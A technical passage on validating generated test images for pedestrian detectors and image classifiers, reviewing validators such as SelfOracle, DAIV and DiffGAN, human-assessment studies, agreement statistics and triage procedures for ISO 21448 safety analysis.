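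A GAN's discriminator is also a synthetic-image detector, and some test tools use it as a filter. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) searches a GAN's latent codes for small images on which two classifiers disagree, then discards those that the discriminator classifies as unrealistic. This can remove the generator's gross failures, but GAN training optimises the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, so the faults that survive training tend to be those the discriminator fails to detect.

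DiffGAN's second filter compares each generated picture with the most similar real one. It uses the structural similarity index, which combines brightness, contrast and structure, and rejects pictures that score below 40%. Aghababaeyan and colleagues set this limit by labelling 1,000 generated pictures by hand and found that the invalid ones scored below it. The limit may also reject valid pictures that have no close match in the real data. This is probably less of a problem for handwritten digits, which resemble each other closely, than for road scenes, which may contain unusual vehicles.

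### Reconstruction error as a test of validity

Out-of-distribution validators check whether an image resembles the training data of the system under test. Two of them, SelfOracle and DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation), train a variational autoencoder on that data, which usually reconstructs images less accurately when they differ from the data.

SelfOracle measures the reconstruction error e, the difference between an image and its rebuilt version. It fits a Gamma distribution with density f to the errors on the training images and sets the threshold θ so that only a chosen share ε of such images would exceed it:

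$$\int_{\theta}^{\infty} f(e)\,de=\varepsilon$$

An image with an error above θ counts as invalid. With ε = 0.01%, the check would mistakenly reject about 10 in 100,000 ordinary images.

DAIV's decoder returns a mean and a spread for each pixel instead of a single value. Its reconstruction fidelity R is the negative of two losses, one for the reconstruction error and one for the spread, so a higher R is better. To set the threshold, DAIV also needs a set of images that are certainly invalid, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. It tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates these images from the valid ones:

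$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}F(\theta)$$

Here F is the F-measure, which combines precision and recall. An image with R below θ* counts as invalid. The threshold depends on the choice of invalid set. If the fidelity values of the valid and invalid images overlap, no threshold separates them well.

### How well the validators agree with people

Riccio and Tonella compared both validators with their 220 human assessors, using five tools that generate test inputs. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal values of a generative model, and DeepJanus changes the outlines of digits. The tasks were to classify handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Each tool produced 100 failing images for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet, except that Riccio and Tonella could not apply DeepJanus to photographs.

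Two people judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two disagreed. The validators accepted 84% of all images, and their verdicts matched the human verdicts 78% of the time. Both figures are averages over tools, tasks and validators. The results are less favourable when the counts are added up for the 914 images on which both people agreed.

| Task | Validator | Valid, accepted | Valid, rejected | Invalid, accepted | Invalid, rejected |
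|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | DAIV | 321 | 138 | 19 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits | SelfOracle | 399 | 60 | 19 | 0 |
| House numbers | DAIV | 218 | 78 | 30 | 40 |
| House numbers | SelfOracle | 249 | 47 | 41 | 29 |
| ImageNet | Either | 64 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

People considered about 90% of these images valid, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with them more often than either validator did. DAIV rejected 256 images, of which 216 were valid, and SelfOracle rejected 136, of which 107 were valid. Neither validator caught any of the 19 invalid handwritten digits.

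SelfOracle's 29 correct rejections are also weak evidence that it can detect invalid images. All of them were black-and-white house numbers from DeepJanus, which SelfOracle evidently rejected because it had learned to expect colour. It rejected almost all of DeepJanus's images, including 46 that people could read, but none of the 40 invalid house numbers from the other tools.

On ImageNet, both validators matched people 87% of the time on average, their best result, but only because they accepted every image and most were valid. Of the ten Sinvad images on which the assessors agreed, four showed no recognisable object, and both validators accepted all four. Riccio and Tonella explain that an autoencoder trained on such varied photographs learns edges and textures that let it rebuild almost any picture, including an incoherent one. Road photographs are similarly detailed, so a validator of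 this kind may well accept a pedestrian whose leg merges into the kerb. However, the ImageNet sample is small, and every image was meant to show a pizza.

Neither validator checks the reference label, so either could accept an empty crossing whose label records a pedestrian.

### Why rare conditions look invalid

Engineers use generators to create situations that are missing from their recordings, but a validator trained on those recordings may reject them. Limiting SelfOracle's false-alarm rate does not prevent this, because the rate is an average over the training images. Suppose engineers choose a false-alarm rate of ε = 1%, and pedestrians in heavy rain at night appear in 0.5% of the training images. The validator could reject all of these scenes and still have half of its permitted false alarms left. The detector has also had little training on such scenes, so its genuine failures are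 likely to be concentrated there.

A high reconstruction error can come from an unusual scene or from the editing method. Baresi and colleagues edited images from a driving simulator to show new conditions and measured how well an autoencoder trained on the original driving data could rebuild them. For the least familiar conditions, such as night, forest and dust storm, the average error was 0.218 when an editing model changed the whole image according to an instruction. Inpainting around the road gave errors of at most 0.078 for these conditions. Most of the error in the first case therefore came from how the model edited the image, including any artefacts and how strongly it applied the new condition. A threshold of 0.1 would discard the average instruction-edited scene and keep the average inpainted one, though both were meant to show the same conditions.

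If engineers have even a few dozen real photographs of a rare condition, they can run the validator on those first. If it rejects many of them, its rejection of a generated scene with the same condition is weak evidence of artefacts.

### Comparing the road before and after an edit

A validity check designed for a specific task doesn't need a general model of what normal images look like. Baresi and colleagues tested mainly lane-keeping systems, so they checked only whether an edit had preserved the road. They used a segmentation model to mark the road in the original and edited images, then scored the similarity of the two masks from 0 to 1. In their examples, an edit that left the road straight scored 0.983 and one that bent it to the left scored 0.732.

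The check's limit of 0.9 came from comparing 150 simulator images of straight roads, left turns and right turns. The check accepted about 52% of the images from instruction editing, 88% from inpainting followed by refinement of the whole image, and more than 99% from inpainting alone. Inpainting alone did best because it keeps the original road.

People then compared the roads in 108 pairs of original and edited images, half of which had passed the check. At least two thirds of them agreed on 87 pairs.

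| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepts | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejects | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 3%, which is 3 of all 87 pairs. Those 3 are 13% of the 23 pairs in which people saw a different road, and 6% of the 51 pairs that the check accepted. The check was also too strict, since 16 of its 36 rejections were wrong. This is a reasonable trade for a lane-keeping test, because replacing a rejected image takes only the time to generate another.

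A grid on a pedestrian's coat or a shadow that falls towards the sun does not change the road mask. Such artefacts may have caused some of the failures that Baresi and colleagues found. In the night, forest and dust-storm scenes, the four lane-keeping systems left the road or collided 252 times with instruction editing, 61 times with inpainting and 50 times with inpainting and refinement. All of these images had passed the check or came from a fast model trained to imitate the editing method. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the lower realism of the instruction-edited images may have misled the systems. Alternatively, instruction editing may darken the road itself in night scenes while inpainting leaves it in daylight, which would make the instruction-edited scenes a harder and arguably fairer test.

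For tests in city traffic, the check also covered pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights, each of which had to reach 0.9. This should catch an edit that erases a large pedestrian, but not one that turns a red light green, because the mask records the light's shape, not its colour. The driving system ran 25 red lights in the edited scenes and none in the originals, so it would be worth checking the lights in those images before blaming the system.

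### From a marked fault to a cause

An artefact detector can correctly flag a fault that did not cause the misdetection. A generated street image may contain a melted shop sign and a pedestrian in a dark coat whom the pedestrian detector would miss even if the sign were intact. Engineers can narrow down the cause by checking whether the fault lies on the missed object, then repairing the fault and running the pedestrian detector again.

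Let A be the artefact mask and O the area of the pedestrian, enlarged by a margin that takes in the outline and the contact shadow. The useful measure is the share of this area that the mask covers:

$$c=\frac{|A\cap O|}{|O|}$$

Intersection over union would be misleading here. If O has 1,000 pixels and a mask of 5,000 pixels covers 800 of them, c is 80%, but the intersection over union is only 15%.

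Some overlap will occur by chance, especially since generators make many of their mistakes on people. Engineers should therefore also compute c for pedestrians that the detector finds. Suppose that, in randomly generated images, the mask covers at least a quarter of the pedestrian's area in 30% of misses and 20% of detections. If the faults had no effect, the two shares would be about equal. The difference suggests that these faults explain about (0.30 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 12.5%, of the misses, rather than 30%. Even this may be too high, because small pedestrians are harder to draw and to detect. The comparison should therefore use pedestrians of similar size.

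For a single failure with a high c, the next step is the repair test from the section on controls. Zhang, Xu and colleagues automate the repair with a program that widens the mask slightly, cuts out a patch 50% larger than the fault, inpaints the fault at this larger scale and pastes the patch back. If the detector then finds the pedestrian, and the same repair on an undamaged part of the image has no such effect, the failure is probably spurious. If the detector still misses the pedestrian, the marked fault probably does not fully explain the failure.

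An image with a low c may still contain an artefact. The mask often missed artefacts from unfamiliar diffusion models, and it would not show a faint grid at all. A detector failure on such an image stays undecided until it has been tested with another control.

### Checks inside the search

It seems efficient to build a check V into the search, so that the search never spends time on invalid images:

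$$\max_{z}\;L\big(D(G(z)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(G(z))\ge\theta$$

The search then favours images that pass the validity check and make the detector fail. These include genuine detector failures, but also faulty images that the check wrongly accepts.

Suppose the check catches 95% of faulty images when engineers test it on random ones. In an evolutionary search, 5 of 100 faulty candidates pass. The search breeds 100 new candidates from those 5, and if 80 inherit whatever got their parents past the check, 80 faulty images pass in the next round. The same check now catches only 20% of the faulty images. A search with access to the check's gradients can also compute changes that directly raise the check's score, just as it does with the detector's loss.

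Using the check as a penalty instead of a fixed limit has the same weakness. If a second check is added to the objective, the search can exploit the errors of both.

To save computing time, Aghababaeyan and colleagues apply both of DiffGAN's filters only after the search has finished. The search is therefore not rewarded for passing the filters, but some of its effort goes into images that they later discard. A filter applied afterwards can still be less accurate on the search's images than on random ones, because an artefact that causes an error in the detector may also cause one in a filter with a similar network. Engineers should therefore measure the filter's error rate on a labelled sample of the failures that the search found.

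## Human review and the order of checks

To measure how often a filter is wrong, engineers need a sample of failures that people have judged. The value of those judgements depends largely on how the engineers ask their questions.

### Four questions for a reviewer

A "no" to "Is this a valid test image?" could mean a smeared pedestrian, a wrong label or an impossible shadow. Engineers should instead ask four questions and record each answer separately:

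- What is the object at this position?
- Do the class and box in the reference label fit it?
- Is there a visible fault on the object or right next to it?
- Could a camera record this scene?

The question about the object should be open-ended, because "Do you see a pedestrian?" suggests an answer. In the human assessment for *XMutant* (2025), a test generator, one answer covered both validity and the label. An image counted as valid if people named any digit, and as having kept its label if they named the intended digit.

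Reviewers should see the reference box only after naming the object. Small objects need particular care because automatic labelling can leave them without a box. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* kept only automatically generated boxes that covered at least 5% of the image. A pedestrian 150 pixels tall and 60 wide covers under 2% of a 1,024 × 512 pixel image, so the same rule would remove that pedestrian's box.

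People disagree most about faults. Burgess and colleagues showed pictures of hands to ten people, who split five to five on some of them. One of these pictures had a blurry hand, and another showed a robot with deformed hands, although the instructions asked about human hands. Instructions for road scenes should therefore define how far "next to" extends and whether blur counts as a fault.

For the camera question, reviewers should judge whether the light, sizes and positions in the image could occur together, not whether the image is a real photograph. An unusual costume passes, but a shadow that points towards the sun does not. People are bad at judging whether an image is a real photograph. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested 136 lay people on photographs of damaged goods and similar evidence, mixed with generated versions. Participants were right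 64.8% of the time, and no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators.

### Blinding and real photographs

Reviewers should not know what the detector reported, or that a search selected the image because the detector failed. A reviewer who knows that the detector missed a pedestrian will look for a reason and may blame ordinary blur. Engineers can hide this information by mixing the failures with real photographs and with generated images on which the detector succeeded.

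The photographs should include some in which the detector also missed a pedestrian, to show how often reviewers report faults in scenes that are merely difficult. Suppose reviewers report a fault in 40% of the generated failures and 15% of these photographs. If their false-alarm rate is the same for both, about 29% of the generated failures have a real fault that they can see, since (0.40 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15) = 0.29.

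In their 2024 driving study, Baresi and colleagues asked people to rate the realism of 54 edited images, 18 simulator images and 18 road photographs. Their surveys included control questions with obvious answers. They kept 4,500 of the 5,300 responses and discarded the rest because of failed control questions.

Two or more reviewers should answer independently. For marking faults, an alternative is the relay that *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026) describes, in which three annotators work on each image in turn, each adding the faults that the earlier ones missed. If each finds a given fault 60% of the time, independently of the others, the three together find it 94% of the time. A relay suits images about to undergo a repair test, where a complete mask matters. It cannot measure agreement, because later annotators see the earlier marks.

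### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers look at 100 images for a fault near the pedestrian. Both report one in 20 images and neither does in 60. Reviewer A alone reports one in 12, and reviewer B alone in 8. They agree on 80%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A says "fault" for 32% of the images and B for 28%, so

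$$p_e=0.32\times0.28+0.68\times0.72=0.579,\qquad \kappa=\frac{0.80-0.579}{1-0.579}=0.52$$

Kappa can be low even when reviewers rarely disagree. Suppose reviewers A and B both accept the label on 94 images, both reject it on 1, A alone accepts it on 3 and B alone on 2. They agree on 95% of the images, but kappa is only 0.26, because two reviewers who accept nearly everything would agree on 93% by chance. Engineers should therefore report the four counts along with kappa.

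Many studies drop images on which people disagree. In triage, detector failures on these images should stay in the undecided group, since dim light and small figures cause both people to disagree and detectors to miss.

### The 2024 benchmark of generators

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared VAEs, GANs and a diffusion model as test generators for image classifiers. For each generator and task, they ran the same genetic search from up to 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly. The search changed each image's latent code until the classifier made an error or the budget ran out.

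They recruited 364 participants for 182 surveys, and two assessors judged each image. Each assessor chose the class they saw or marked the image as outside the domain. The table gives the results for the larger of two mutation sizes. "Valid" is the share of all failures that both assessors placed in the domain, and "label kept" is the share of valid images that still showed the original class.

| Task | Valid: VAE | Valid: GAN | Valid: diffusion | Label kept: VAE | Label kept: GAN | Label kept: diffusion |
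|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 74% | 70% | 40% | 49% | 63% | 34% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 39% | 36% | 23% | 31% | 50% | 18% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 31% | 32% | 62% | 33% | 23% | 69% |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 100% | 84% | 94% | 64% | 32% | 56% |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 80% | 87% | 100% | 75% | 51% | 86% |

In total, 363 of the 1,104 failures (33%) were valid and kept their label. The diffusion model did worst on digits, perhaps because it was originally trained on colour images. The VAE's ImageNet results come from only 14 teddy bear images and 25 pizza images.

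The validity rates are probably too low, because images on which the two assessors disagreed count toward the total but not as valid. Of the diffusion model's 87 failures on digits, 35 were valid, and the other 52 include both unreadable and disputed images. Maryam and colleagues write that diffusion preserved up to 32 times more labels than the GAN on CIFAR-10, but their counts are 37 and 5, which is a difference of 32 and a factor of about 7.

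The diffusion model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is now old, so these rates are history rather than a guide to current generators.

### Later human assessments

*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that changes a detail in a photograph's caption and generates a new image with the same layout. Five people judged each image, and four had to agree. In a random sample of 300 ImageNet edits, 99.7% kept their label, compared with 82.7% among 100 edits that a ResNet18 classifier got wrong.

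A lower rate among failures makes sense, because an image with a wrong label counts as a failure whenever the classifier is right. But the two figures are inconsistent. The classifier failed on 53% of all the edits, so if 17.3% of those failures had lost their label, at least 9% of all edits must have lost it. That would be about 28 in the random sample of 300, but people found only one. Differences in the questions or the participants might explain the gap.

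The researchers also checked edits of simulated driving scenes. People found that roads survived in 98.9% of the images and vehicles in all of them, but pedestrians survived in only 11 of 13 images (84.6%). A segmentation model's errors on pedestrians rose by 34 percentage points on the edited scenes. If about 15% of the pedestrians had vanished while their labels remained, wrong labels could account for a large part of that rise.

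In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) introduced HyNeA, which uses gradients from the model under test to steer a diffusion model. From 20 usable survey responses, they estimated that 79% of HyNeA's ImageNet images still showed the original class, compared with 46% for GIFTbench, another diffusion tool, and 29% for a version of Mimicry. Agreement among the raters was only fair (Fleiss' kappa = 0.34).

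They also tested the object detector YOLOv8 on 50 of HyNeA's driving scenes and changed the class of all five of its most confident detections in every scene. Nobody rated these images in the survey. The published examples look intact, but the study did not measure how often labels were preserved in these scenes, which are the part of the study closest to road testing.

### Valid images with faults that people cannot see

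Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar features of synthetic images could have caused some of the failures in *DILLEMA*. They argue that many of the failures are still genuine, because people agreed strongly about what the images showed. This argument holds only if people and networks are sensitive to the same faults.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, tested which spatial frequencies 14 people and 76 classifiers use to recognise images. They added noise to greyscale photographs, one frequency band at a time, and measured how much it impaired recognition. People relied on a band one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency is twice its lowest. The classifiers' bands were two to four times as wide, so some noise impaired the classifiers but not people.

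In images 224 pixels wide, people's sensitivity typically peaked between 28 and 56 cycles per image. A grid that alternates at every pixel has 112 cycles, one to two octaves higher. A reviewer may therefore easily recognise a pedestrian through a grid that disrupts a network. The study used classifiers and random noise, so it does not show how often this happens with a detector.

People often fail to notice such traces. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* reports a study of inpainted images in which 153 people reached 63.8% accuracy and a frequency-based tool reached 94.2%.

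So an image that looks valid may still contain the artefact that caused the failure. In the invented example from the section on search, artefacts cause 825 of the 1,000 failures, 137 are genuine and 38 are neither. Suppose half of the artefacts are invisible, and reviewers notice 80% of the others but wrongly report a fault in 10% of the failures not caused by artefacts. Of the 652 images that reviewers pass, 495 still contain such an artefact. Review raises the genuine share only from 14% to 19%.

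### Two checks in a row

A better filter could combine reviewers with measurements of the spectrum. Suppose it sets aside 80% of the artefact failures and 10% of the others. Suppose also that engineers then give descriptions of the remaining scenes to a second generator, which reproduces 70% of the genuine failures, 10% of the artefact failures and 5% of the rest.

| Stage | From artefacts | Genuine | From neither | Total | Genuine share |
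|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | 825 | 137 | 38 | 1,000 | 14% |
| After the filter | 165 | 123 | 34 | 322 | 38% |
| After the second generator | 17 | 86 | 2 | 105 | 83% |

The two checks raise the share of failures that are genuine from 14% to 83%, but they discard 51 of the 137 genuine failures, 14 at the filter and 37 at the second generator.

Reversing the checks would leave the same 105 failures, because a failure has to pass both, but the order affects how long the checks take. With five new images per failure and 50 seconds per image, the second generator takes 69 hours for all 1,000 failures and 22 hours for the 322 that pass the filter. Two reviewers who each spend a minute per image need a combined 33 hours for 1,000 failures and 11 hours for 322.

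Quick automatic checks should come first. Reviewers should then confirm the object and the label before anyone uses the second generator, because a comparison with a wrong label is meaningless. Repair and transfer tests need individual attention, so they should come last unless a failure looks dangerous enough to justify running them immediately.

Reviewers do not need to see every image. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, trained a model to separate valid from invalid test images, using several measures of how much two images differ. They used active learning, in which the model's results guide which images people label next. Active learning improved average accuracy by 7.5% over the same approach without it. Such a model learns to imitate the reviewers, so it also misses artefacts they cannot see.

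### When the checks make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that the checks err independently, meaning an artefact that gets past the filter is no more likely than any other to recur with the second generator. This assumption fails for a faint grid from a decoder that both generators share, because people can't see the grid and it recurs with the second generator.

In the example, 10% of all artefact failures, or about 82, recur with the second generator. If all 82 are among the 165 that the filter missed, about 170 failures pass both checks and only 51% of them are genuine, even though each check has the same error rate as before.

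Checks that work in different ways are less likely to share mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that people's errors were largely uncorrelated with those of four vision-language models, while the models' errors correlated strongly with each other. Adding a human reviewer to a model may therefore help more than adding a second model, although the task in the study was to recognise generated images, not to find faults in them.

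Engineers should also review a random sample of the failures that each check set aside. The filter set aside 678, of which 14 (2%) were genuine, and the second generator set aside 217, of which 37 (17%) were genuine. A sample of 50 from each group would contain about one and about nine genuine failures respectively, so the second group deserves more attention. Even if a sample of 50 from the filter's group contained none, about 40 genuine failures could still be among the 678.

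The sampled failures need a stronger test than the one that rejected them, such as a repair test or a real photograph. *SR-Prominence* (2026) provides a precedent from image enlargement. Artefact detectors had proposed most of the faults in its dataset, so the researchers used hand-marked faults to estimate what those detectors had missed. They concluded that their procedure would find almost all of the prominent faults, although a hand-marked sample cannot reveal faults that people do not see.

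### Artefacts with a real counterpart

Some generator artefacts resemble faults that real cameras record. A generator may add a smudge that looks like dirt on the lens, and the grid on the pedestrian's coat may resemble the moiré pattern that a camera produces on finely woven cloth. Removing the smudge may restore the detection, but if the engineers then file the failure as spurious, they may overlook how real dirt affects the detector.

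Vibration is another example. In *Giving AI a Headache* (2026), sound shook a camera, and the average confidence of the YOLOv11 detector fell by more than 7% at resonant frequencies. The detector also reported objects in blank areas, perhaps because the distortion formed patterns. The sound was a deliberate attack, so the experiments do not show whether an engine or a rough road has the same effect.

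Engineers can settle such cases by reproducing the effect in real photographs. They can photograph a pedestrian through a dirty lens, or compress photographs with the vehicle's own settings, and run the detector on the results. If it fails, the photographs are the evidence, rather than the generated image that prompted the test. If the vehicle's detector receives uncompressed frames, compression blocks in a test image have no counterpart in that vehicle.

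Compressing the generated image instead would give an ambiguous result, because compression can also remove generator traces, as *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) notes. If the detector recovers, the compression may have removed the grid that caused the miss, and the engineers would then have learned little about compression on the road.

### The triage record

For SalArt-VQA, Zhang, Sun and colleagues had annotators record the type of fault, the part of the scene, a box and a written statement of the evidence. A triage record needs this information and enough detail to repeat the test. Here is an invented record for the dusk pedestrian, in which the grid and the dim light cause the miss together:

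| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Undecided. The miss needs both the grid and the dusk. |
| Image | Lossless file, scene description, seed 4127 |
| Versions | Generator, decoder, editing software and detector, each with its exact version and settings |
| Reviewers | Both named a pedestrian and accepted the box. Neither saw a fault. Both thought a camera could record the scene. |
| Evidence | Confidence 0.45 with the grid and 0.55 after repair, at a threshold of 0.5. Found at noon with the grid. Missed in 4 of 5 images with new seeds and 1 of 5 from a second generator. |
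| Remaining doubt | The repair may have lightened the coat. No real photograph at dusk. |
| Next step | Photograph a dark coat on wet asphalt at dusk. |

The file should be lossless because lossy compression can erase the trace being investigated. The seed lets another engineer generate the same image, but only with the same software and settings.

### Before listing a triggering condition

A scene that passes every check on generated images is still only a potential triggering condition. The definitions in ISO 21448 imply that engineers need more evidence before they can call it a triggering condition.

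Engineers first have to describe the condition as part of a scenario, without referring to a prompt or seed. "Dark clothing against wet asphalt in low light, at 30 to 50 metres" is specific enough to stage or to look for in recordings. For dirt on the lens, the description should include how much of the view the dirt covers. Engineers then need real images with the condition in which the detector fails, and comparable images without it in which the detector succeeds.

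Engineers also have to show what the vehicle does, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may find the same pedestrian in the next. They can replay the real recordings through the complete system, or stage the scene on a test track with a dummy, and check whether the vehicle brakes. If it brakes in time, they have found an output insufficiency but have not yet established a triggering condition.
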